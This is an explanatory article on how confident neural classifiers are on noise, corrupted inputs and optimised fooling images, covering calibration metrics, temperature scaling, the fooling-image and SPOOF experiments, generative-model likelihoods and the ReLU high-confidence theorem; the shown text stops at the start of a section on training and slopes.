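# How confident neural classifiers are on unfamiliar, distorted and meaningless inputs

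## What does a classifier's confidence mean, and when should it be low?

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. One classifier may sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object, while another labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". The classifier reports a probability with each answer, and developers use it to decide when to act on the answer and when to refer the case to a person. For example, a diagnostic system might refer a scan to a doctor whenever the probability falls below 90%.

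This works only if the probability is lower for inputs the classifier handles badly, and often it is not. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network assigned an average probability of 91% to whichever digit it chose.

### From raw scores to a probability

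The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

probability of class k = exp(logit k) ÷ [exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + … + exp(logit K)]

The results are positive and sum to one. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that largest probability is its confidence.

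Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. With two classes, it depends only on the margin, which is the gap between the higher and lower logits, and the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−margin)). A margin of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, 4 gives 0.98 and 8 gives 0.9997. With more classes, the remaining logits also have a weak effect. For example, with three classes and a margin of 4 between the top two logits, confidence is between 0.965 and 0.982, depending on the third logit.

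So even ordinary margins produce near-certainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel use the fast growth of the exponential function to explain why softmax so rarely spreads probability evenly on unfamiliar inputs. Softmax also has no output for "none of these". It divides all the probability among the listed classes, whatever the input, so with K classes its confidence can't fall below 1/K.

Researchers mostly use "confidence" to mean the largest probability a classifier assigns, but some products use the word for a different number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) audited two models that choose among options supplied by the user. One of them reports a rescaled figure that runs from 0, when the probability is spread evenly across the options, to 1, when the model is certain. With four options, a largest probability of 0.70 becomes 0.60 on that scale.

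### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the predictions it makes with 0.7 confidence, 70% should be correct, and likewise at every other level. Calibration describes groups of predictions, and as Brom stresses, users can't tell from it whether a single prediction is right.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

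ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.70. It gets 51 of the 60 right, or 85%, which is 10 points below its confidence. It gets 28 of the 40 right, or 70%, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE), which weights each gap by its share of the predictions, is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. This classifier is overconfident, but the ECE alone doesn't show that because it uses the absolute value of each gap.

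Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made this measure standard for neural networks. They tested image and document classifiers and found ECEs typically between 4 and 10 points. The highest, 16.5 points, came from a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. An older five-layer design had an ECE of 4.9 points on the same images. The researchers explain this through the training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce this loss by becoming more confident in those answers, and a large network has more capacity to do so.

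The diagnosis has not held for every later design. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that a network's structure matters more than its size, and that recent image models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated (cited in Lane, 2025, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*).

### Temperature scaling

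Guo and colleagues also introduced temperature scaling, which became the standard correction. It divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax. In the two-class example, T = 2 reduces the margin from 4 to 2 and the confidence from 0.98 to 0.88.

To choose T, an engineer keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for the value that minimises the loss on labelled examples not used in training. Because there is only one number to fit, the search takes a fraction of a second. Dividing all logits by a positive T never changes which one is largest, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same. Confidence falls towards 1/K as T grows, and a T below 1 raises it above its original value.

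Temperature scaling is crude but works well. It reduced the ECE of the CIFAR-100 network from 16.5 points to 1.3, and that of a film review classifier from 6.6 to 1.8. It didn't help on one news dataset, where the ECE was already below one point. The method assumes that the held-out examples and future inputs come from the same distribution, so the fitted T can be wrong when the inputs shift.

### What ECE can hide

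The choice of bins can hide calibration errors. If the classifier in the 100-prediction example got 34 of the 40 lower-confidence answers right instead of 28, it would be overconfident by 10 points on the higher-confidence answers and underconfident by 15 points on the rest. The ECE would be 12 points with two bins but zero with a single bin, because the average confidence and the accuracy across all 100 predictions would both be 0.85.

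Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, warn that the binned measure can be zero for a miscalibrated model and that the number of bins is critical. Using more bins leaves fewer predictions in each. In a toy example from *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), sorting nine predictions into ten bins instead of five leaves half the bins empty and two with one prediction each. Chatterjee and Barber also restate a proof that, without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence, every estimator of the squared form of ECE has a worst-case error that stays large however much data one collects. Their alternative avoids bins by sorting predictions by confidence and comparing adjacent ones, but it still requires accuracy to vary reasonably smoothly with confidence.

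Small samples inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated classifier that makes ten predictions at 0.70 will get seven right on average, but the count in any one batch typically differs from seven by about 1.1. Because ECE takes absolute values, these chance differences do not cancel, and the bin typically shows a gap of 11 points when the true gap is zero. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with realistic confidences and scored it on 200 predictions at a time, in 15 bins. The binned measure systematically reported large errors. In a further simulation, also with the squared form of the measure, they needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a miscalibration of 2 points. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. A difference of a point or two in ECE between classifiers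 on a few hundred test sentences is therefore weak evidence that their calibration differs.

High accuracy can also make a classifier look well calibrated. If a classifier errs on 2% of its inputs, its average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy by more than 2 points, however extreme its probabilities are. For example, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.4 points on house-number images for a network with an error rate of about 2%.

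The most consequential weakness of ECE is that a classifier can score perfectly even when its confidence carries no information. Lane describes a two-class problem in which 60% of the examples belong to the first class. A classifier that assigns every input to the first class with confidence 0.60 is right 60% of the time and has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is the same for an easy case, a hard case and a screen of static.

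### Three different demands

People use "overconfident" to describe three problems with classifiers, and a classifier can have one without the others.

One complaint about calibration is that confidence exceeds accuracy on inputs that have correct labels. This applies to blurred photographs and unfamiliar writing styles as much as to ordinary test data, but calibration has to be checked separately for each. Brom set a commercial model's confidence threshold on English text so that 95% of the accepted answers would be right, then tried the same threshold in 51 other language settings and found that it met the 95% target in 8 of them.

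Another complaint is that confidence ranks answers badly. A good ranking gives wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs lower confidence than right answers on familiar inputs, whatever the absolute values. A user can then set a threshold and refer everything below it for review. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence values score 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. Any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the AUROC unchanged, which is why *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it to ECE for confidence signals whose scale is unreliable.

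Researchers compute AUROCs over different pairs of groups, so a reader needs to know which pair was used. Failure prediction, as *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) defines it, separates right answers from wrong ones. Out-of-distribution detection separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, whether or not the classifier got them right. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object to evaluating out-of-distribution detection when the stated purpose is to catch errors, because it rewards high confidence on familiar images that the classifier got wrong. They also caution that a change to a classifier that causes extra mistakes can raise its AUROC for failure prediction if the new mistakes are easy to spot.

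The strictest criticism concerns invalid inputs, those to which none of the labels applies. It holds that no class deserves more probability than another, so the output should be close to uniform and the confidence close to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. This is 0.50 for two classes, 0.33 for three and 0.01 for a hundred. This standard sets a specific confidence level, whereas a ranking standard requires only that static get lower confidence than real photographs.

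Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiments show how much the last two requirements can differ. MNIST is the set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of photographs like CIFAR-100, but with ten classes. The AUROC here is the probability that the classifier is more confident on a genuine test image than on a noise image.

| Classifier trained on | Noise | Mean confidence on noise | 1/K | AUROC |
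| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Gaussian | 91% | 10% | 90% |
| MNIST | Uniform | 83% | 10% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 77% | 10% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian | 77% | 1% | 88% |

The results in every row fail the 1/K standard badly. They range from decent to nearly perfect by the ranking standard, because confidence on the genuine images was mostly even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that a softmax probability is misleading on its own but useful when compared with the probabilities of other inputs.

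### Why calibration on familiar data is not enough

It would be convenient if a classifier that is calibrated on ordinary test data met the other two demands as well. Neither follows.

A classifier can be well calibrated and still fail to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. If it is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.80, it has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 50%. A classifier can also rank well and be badly calibrated. One with the same accuracy that reports 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one ranks them perfectly but overstates its accuracy by nearly 19 points. With two classes, temperature scaling can reduce a large ECE to a negligible one without changing the order of the inputs, so the AUROC stays the same. With three or more classes, some inputs can swap places. Brom cites an example from a working system, a 2026 study by Fadli and colleagues of the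 same commercial model on Indonesian regional languages, where the calibration error did not grow but the ranking of right and wrong answers got worse.

The gap is wider for invalid inputs, because calibration compares confidence with the share of right answers, and an invalid input has no right answer. Two digit classifiers could give identical outputs on every image of a digit, yet have confidences of 0.10 and 0.99 on static. Both would have the same ECE, AUROC for failure prediction and fitted temperature on any test set of labelled digits. Ordinary training would not favour either classifier, because the loss is a sum over training examples, which do not include static. The output on static is a by-product of the network's design and what it learned from digits.

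Temperature scaling after training cannot lower a classifier's confidence on noise without also lowering it on genuine images. In a two-class problem, a noise image whose logits differ by 4 needs a temperature of 20 to bring its confidence down to 0.55. At that temperature, confidence on a genuine image whose logits differ by 8 falls from 0.9997 to 0.60.

### The kinds of unusual input

The experiments on this subject use several sorts of unusual input, and which demand is fair depends on whether a correct label survives.

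Inputs from another domain come from a different source but pose the same task, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is given reviews of kitchen appliances. Corrupted inputs are ordinary inputs that have been degraded, such as by blur or noise in an image or typing errors in a text. A widely used image benchmark applies 15 such corruptions at 5 strengths each. Neither kind of change normally alters the right answer, so it is reasonable to ask for calibration in both cases.

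Optimised inputs are made by a search procedure that alters an image step by step, keeping the changes that raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen class. The result may look like static or an abstract pattern to a person. Shuffled inputs contain all the words of a sentence in random order. It is debatable whether a shuffled sentence still has a correct label.

Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is unfamiliar, but "ape" is still the correct answer, whereas a meerkat or a house number has no correct answer. All of these inputs count as out-of-distribution, whether or not they have a correct answer.

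### Text classifiers and their tasks

Most recent experiments on text classifiers use fine-tuned transformers. A transformer is a neural network that builds a representation of each word from the other words in the passage. Engineers train it in two stages. In pretraining, they hide some of the words in a very large amount of ordinary text and train the network to fill them in, which requires no human labelling. In fine-tuning, they add a small classification layer with one logit per class and continue training the whole network on labelled examples of the task. The loss is the same as for the image classifiers, so it also keeps falling as the margins widen.

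The two models that appear most often are BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook pretrained for longer on more text. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) lists both at 110 million parameters, which is very small compared with current language models.

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, according to whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is performing", contradicts "The stage is empty" and is neutral towards "The man is famous". With three classes, 1/K is 0.33. The main datasets are SNLI and the more varied MNLI.

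People often disagree about the answer to an NLI item, which makes confidence harder to measure. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used ambiguous NLI items with 100 human judgements each. Temperatures fitted to the spread of those judgements were roughly two to three and a half times as high as temperatures fitted to single labels. The items come from a dataset built to expose disagreement, so the effect on ordinary NLI data is presumably smaller. Still, when human readers are divided on a question, a confidence of 0.95 is doubtful even if it is calibrated.

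Paraphrase detection also uses pairs of sentences, which are classified by whether they mean the same thing. The best-known dataset, Quora Question Pairs, contains questions from the website Quora. Sentiment classification labels a single text, usually a review, by how favourable it is. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, built from film reviews, has a two-class and a five-class version. Grammatical acceptability is the task of judging whether a sentence is well formed. Its standard dataset, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), contains examples from the linguistics literature. "The cat sat on the mat" is acceptable and "Cat the mat on sat the" is not, so a shuffled sentence usually has an obvious correct label in this task, unlike in the others.

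## What did the fooling-image experiments show?

The best-known evidence that a classifier can be almost certain about an invalid input comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). The researchers searched for images that a trained network would assign to a chosen class with high confidence. They had hoped to get recognisable pictures of that class, but most of the results, which they called fooling images, looked like static or abstract patterns. The network still classified many of them with more than 99% confidence.

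### How the search worked

The experiments used two networks. LeNet, a small network trained on the MNIST digits, misclassified 0.94% of test digits. AlexNet, a much larger network, was trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. It misclassified 42.6% of test photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random and keeps the alterations that raise a score. Their version searches for images for all the classes at once and stores the best one for each. At every step it picks a stored image, alters a copy and runs the copy through the network. If the copy gets a higher probability for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaces that image. An altered copy of the best image for one class can therefore become the best image for another. The search uses only the network's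 output probabilities, not its weights.

The results depend heavily on how the algorithm represents an image. In the direct encoding, each pixel has its own brightness value, or three colour values for ImageNet. The values start out random, and each alteration changes a random selection of them. Because the pixels change independently, the images look like static.

The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. The algorithm alters this network instead of the pixels. The network's functions include sine waves and bell curves, which produce repetition and mirror symmetry. CPPNs can draw recognisable things. Users of the website Picbreeder had bred CPPN images by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for these often matched what the user thought the picture showed. So the encoding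 itself doesn't explain why the fooling images were unrecognisable.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which does require the network's weights. It calculates how each pixel affects the probability of the chosen class, then changes all the pixels slightly to raise that probability. Starting from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus a little noise, the method produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Adding a penalty on strong pixel values made the shapes easier to recognise and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%.

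### What the networks did

LeNet was easy to fool. Within 200 generations of the search, its median confidence in the images was 99.99% with either encoding. The CPPN images for "1" tended to contain vertical bars, and those for "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

The researchers suspected that MNIST was too small a dataset, so they repeated the search on AlexNet. The direct encoding did much worse there. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations.

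AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs was 86.7% when it was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. A confidence threshold high enough to reject half of the CPPN images would therefore also reject more than half of the photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Confidence fails both the 1/K standard and the ranking standard on the CPPN images, whereas it failed only the 1/K standard on Hendrycks and Gimpel's random noise.

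Some of the images contain recognizable features of the object the network named. The one for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white. Once told the label, a viewer can often see why the network chose it. Many of the CPPN images repeat one such feature. When the researchers erased some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that the repetition had raised it. They concluded that the networks learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of an object.

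Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to fake. The researchers suggest two possible reasons, both related to the many dog and cat breeds in ImageNet. The network was trained on more images of dogs and cats, so it may have overfitted them less. It is also hard to find a pattern that raises the score of a Japanese spaniel without raising that of a Blenheim spaniel. When both scores rise, softmax divides the probability between them.

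### Newer networks

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both searches on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is deeper than AlexNet but is also built from convolutions, which are small filters applied across the whole image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a 2020 design that cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The researchers ran each search at its original length and again with 50,000 trial images per class. The original lengths work out to 2,000 per class for CPPN images and 8,000 for the direct encoding.

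They also introduced a simpler method, SPOOF, which gives the paper its name. It starts with a black image, then picks one colour value of one pixel at random and changes it to a random value. It keeps the change only if the probability of the chosen class goes up, and repeats this step 50,000 times. The table shows the median probability of the chosen class across the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Network | CPPN, original | CPPN, longer | Direct, original | Direct, longer | SPOOF |
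| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 99.2% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 81.8% | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 92.4% | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

The AlexNet results closely match those from 2014 when the searches run for their original lengths, but a longer search raises the figure for the direct encoding from 25.9% to 99.9%. The 2014 figure was low because the search stopped early, and AlexNet had no real resistance to static.

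The SPOOF images are almost entirely black. On average, the method changed between 1% and 4% of the pixels. It worked less well for some classes on AlexNet, which pulled the mean confidence down to 75.4%, well below the median. On ViT-B/16, the mean and median were both above 99%.

ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three to fool with static and with SPOOF. Minderer and colleagues had found that image models without convolutions were among the best calibrated, so good calibration on photographs evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to fooling images. But the comparison covers only one transformer, so it can't show that transformers in general are easier to fool.

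Vision-language models have a related weakness. CLIP, the best known of them, learned from captioned images to score how well an image matches a text. The score is a cosine similarity with a maximum of 1, but even a good match usually gets only about 0.3. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, optimised a single image to match many texts at once. One unrecognisable image, optimised to match the names of 25 ImageNet classes, scored higher than 99.92% of the test photographs of those classes. A search without access to the model's weights produced an image that scored higher than 97.92% of them. Two later models of the same kind, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable.

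These scores are not confidences in the sense used so far. In a test with the titles of ten famous paintings, the best fooling image scored 0.54 or 0.55 on every title, so a classifier choosing among the ten would spread its probability fairly evenly. The attack mainly threatens image search, where the system returns the image that best fits a text and would therefore return the fooling image every time.

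### Found by search, not met by chance

None of these percentages estimates how often a classifier will be confident about a meaningless image it happens to receive. The original CPPN search tried about two million images in each run, according to the parameters that Gupta and colleagues list, and kept the best one for each class. This shows that a modest search can find meaningless images that a classifier labels confidently, but not what share of all meaningless images they make up.

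The 21.59% figure is the median probability that AlexNet gave to a chosen class, so it doesn't show that AlexNet has low confidence on ordinary static. AlexNet could give a patch of static 95% for "jellyfish", and the patch would still count as a failed attempt for the other 999 classes.

Unoptimised noise is better evidence than fooling images of how classifiers respond to inputs met by chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifiers were highly confident on such noise, but they worked on small images with at most 100 classes. Freiberger and colleagues included one random noise image when they tested CLIP on paintings. Its match scores with the titles were between 0.12 and 0.18, about half the score of a true match. High confidence on noise therefore depends on the model, but a search could find fooling images for every model in these experiments.

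Fooling images matter more when someone has a reason to search for them. Nguyen and colleagues give the examples of a security camera that recognises faces and a search engine that ranks pages by their images. A hospital whose scanner sometimes produces blank images needs to know how often its classifier gives them a confident label, which these experiments don't measure.

### Do the images fool other networks?

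Many fooling images made for one network also fooled another, which suggests that they did not only exploit accidents in one network's weights. Nguyen and colleagues trained second copies of AlexNet and LeNet from different random starting weights and swapped the images between the copies. The two copies of AlexNet chose the same class for 64.4% of the images, and the two copies of LeNet for 46.0%, compared with about 0.1% and 10% by chance. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on 17% to 21% of the images.

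High confidence transferred between networks less often than the label did. Both copies of AlexNet gave the same class at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images, compared with 27.3% for the copies of LeNet. The networks evidently learn some of the same features, but each image is also fitted to the network it evolved on.

This suggests averaging the probabilities of several networks, so the researchers ran a new search against the average of three networks with different designs. Averaging made the search harder, but after 4,000 generations it had still found images that reached an average of 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes, with a median of 65.2%. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, so these images fooled all three.

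### Retraining on fooling images

Another defence is to train the network to recognise fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images, filled it with CPPN images from the search and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. They then ran the search again on the new network.

Retraining on fooling images did not protect the MNIST networks. The researchers repeated the cycle of evolving images and retraining until they had a fifteenth network, with fooling images making up about a quarter of its training set. Median confidence on newly evolved images fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but it recovered each time and was 99.15% for the last. Each network learned to recognise the old fooling images, but the search found new ones that fooled it.

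On ImageNet, one round of retraining reduced the median confidence on fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%, with no loss of accuracy on photographs. The researchers suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. The retraining required about seven times as many fooling images as there were photographs in a typical class, and gave no protection without that imbalance.

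The ImageNet success was limited because the retrained network had learned to detect the generator's style rather than an image's lack of meaning. When the researchers gave it 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The new search also used CPPN images, so the 11.7% doesn't measure how the network responds to static.

Gupta and colleagues did test other kinds of image, on networks trained with an extra class of 10,000 fooling images. The direct encoding still reached 99.7% on AlexNet and above 99.9% on ViT-B/16, but fell to 2.6% on ResNet-50. SPOOF got back to at least 97% on all three networks when allowed three times as many trials. However, Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network. The result shows that final-layer retraining is a weak defence, but leaves open how well full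 retraining would work on a modern network.

The pattern was similar for CLIP with a different defence. Freiberger and colleagues moved its representations of images and texts closer together, after which their existing fooling image outscored only 3.2% of real photographs, down from 99.92%. A new image optimised against the altered model still outscored 63.2%. Training on invalid examples has worked better for text classifiers, although those tests usually don't search for new examples that fool the retrained model.

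### The explanation from discriminative training

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that AlexNet and LeNet can be fooled because they are discriminative models, which learn only the probability of each label given an image, p(y|x). Training places boundaries between the examples of different classes. Those boundaries extend through the whole space of possible images, so every image falls in some class's region, even if it is unlike anything in the training set.

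The region a network assigns to a class can be vastly larger than the part that training examples occupy. An image deep inside that region, far from any boundary, can get high confidence even though no real example lies nearby. The fooling images are consistent with this account, but the paper doesn't test it directly. Later work proved that confidence can approach 100% far from the data in networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit.

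The researchers suggested that generative models would be harder to fool. Such a model also learns how probable the image itself is, p(x), so a system could discount the label when p(x) is low. They couldn't test this on ImageNet because the generative models of the time couldn't handle such large images.

### Do generative models resist?

Experiments on handwritten digits support the suggestion. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) reported that classifiers built from generative models were much more robust to unfamiliar inputs than discriminative networks. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested unrecognisable images specifically. They trained a separate generative model for each digit and classified each image as the digit whose model gave it the highest likelihood.

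That alone isn't enough, because the usual formula compares the classes only with one another. Suppose a patch of static has a likelihood of 10⁻⁵⁰ as a "3" and 10⁻⁵⁴ as each of the other digits. All ten values are negligible, but the formula still gives "3" a probability of 99.9%. Schott and colleagues therefore added a small constant to every class's term. If the constant is 10⁻³⁰, the ten terms become nearly equal and confidence drops to 10%. Confidence hardly changes for a genuine digit with a much larger likelihood.

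Adding a constant stopped the classifier built from generative models from giving unrecognisable images high confidence. An ordinary network gave them high confidence, as did one trained to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs. Adding the same kind of constant to ordinary networks did not help, so the protection came from the generative models.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood of other images in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood.

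| Images given to Glow | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| One flat grey | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

Glow assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers, which weren't in its training data, than to new photographs of the kind it was trained on. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value means the model assigned a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the probability of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other types of generative model had the same fault, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't help.

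Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to simple statistics. The pixels of house numbers have about the same average values as those of CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they sit in the middle of the range the model has learned. Making any image greyer raised its likelihood. The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

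Later generative models have the same problem. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test photographs by the probability that various models assigned to them, including a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. Smooth, plain pictures almost always ranked highest. The rankings closely matched how small a file each picture compresses to, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.90 for three of the models. Glow rated simple pictures as more probable even after training on a single, very complex photograph. DINOv2's ranking differed from most of the others, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the low resolution of the photographs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found the same bias in recordings of brain activity, where completely flat signals received high likelihoods.

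A check on p(x) would probably catch the static made with the direct encoding, since Glow rates random noise as extremely improbable. It might well miss a regular CPPN pattern or an almost black SPOOF image. That is an inference from results on other plain images, and a direct test on fooling images could show otherwise. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that likelihood is the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space of all inputs. Nearly all the images in that space are static, so the proof is consistent with the inference.

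Nguyen and colleagues' original proposal, to give the generative model the label as well as the image, has had mixed results. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) tested models of this kind on blends of two images. The models assigned MNIST blends much lower likelihoods than real digits, but they assigned CIFAR-10 blends higher likelihoods than real photographs and classified these ambiguous images with high confidence. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) reported better results with a diffusion model that scores an image together with the label predicted by a separate classifier. The classifier had not been trained on trucks, and when it confidently mislabelled one, the score was much lower than for confident correct answers. However, the trucks were ordinary photographs, and an image optimised to pass the check would be a harder test.

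## Why can a network be more confident far from its training data?

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that fooling images get high confidence because they lie deep inside a class's region, far from any boundary. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that distance alone can have this effect in ReLU networks, a common family. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, they showed that confidence approaches 100% as an input grows in almost any direction. On real data, however, confidence usually falls as inputs become less familiar.

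### The ReLU theorem

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network alternates layers of these units with layers that compute weighted sums. For a given input, some units are on and pass their values along unchanged, while the rest are off and output zero. As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so each logit is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

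Inputs that switch on the same units form a region with flat sides. A network has a finite number of units, so the number of on-off patterns, and therefore of regions, is also finite. The logits change linearly with the input within a region, and their slope can change only at its edges.

Now take an input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin, the input whose values are all zero. The line can't leave a region and come back to it, because the regions are convex: if two points of the line are in a region, everything between them is too. The line therefore crosses each region at most once. Since there are only finitely many, it must at some point enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logits follow a simple formula:

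logit of class k = α × (slope of class k) + (constant of class k)

The logit of the class with the largest slope eventually exceeds all the others, and the gap between it and each of them grows linearly with α. Because these gaps grow without limit, the softmax confidence tends to 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the margin grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance. Confidence is then 0.62 at distance 1, 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20. Adding a constant to the margin only changes the distance at which each confidence is reached. If the margin were 3 lower everywhere, the input would have to move 6 units further to reach the same confidence.

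This is also why temperature scaling can't solve the problem. A temperature of 2 halves the slope, so confidence reaches 0.993 at distance 20 instead of 10. A higher fixed temperature moves that point further out but doesn't remove it.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The network must be piecewise affine. This includes networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average or max pooling, and ReLU or leaky ReLU units.
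- No two classes may have identical slopes for every input value within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this very weak, since ordinary training would hardly ever produce such a tie.
- The direction must not be one in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. A direction chosen at random has zero probability of being one of these, hence "almost every direction".
- The input must be able to grow without limit.

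The proof does not cover smooth units such as the GELU, which is used in BERT and resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured divergence on both sides of a GELU network's training range. A single GELU rises in one direction and flattens towards zero in the other, so one might have expected the network to level off on one side. The experiment suggests that the rounded corner does not prevent divergence.

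Some networks do lose confidence with distance from their training data. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on training examples, and every bump fades as the input moves away from its centre. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the probabilities are close to uniform. Hein and colleagues also prove this and give a formula for how far away the input must be. They describe proving a similar guarantee for an ordinary class of neural networks as an important open problem.

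### How far is far enough?

Images don't meet the last condition, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested how much growth the effect needs in practice by multiplying images of random noise by an increasing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the valid range.

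When the researchers moved those values back into the range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images for every dataset. However, the images were no longer typical noise. If the original values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, multiplying them by 28.1 pushes about 96% of them to the maximum, leaving an almost white picture. The experiment shows that the proof's method can produce confident errors on valid images, but it gives little evidence of how often a classifier would encounter such images.

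*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that ReLU networks often become linear close to the training data. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to forecasting, where one input, the time since a patient's scans, has no natural maximum. As that time goes to infinity, the predictions approach a limiting distribution, and the paper reports that they already reached it at practical horizons, such as a few years beyond the available data.

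### How training makes the slopes steeper

The theorem guarantees only that the margin grows with distance. How fast it grows depends on the weights, and standard training tends to increase them.

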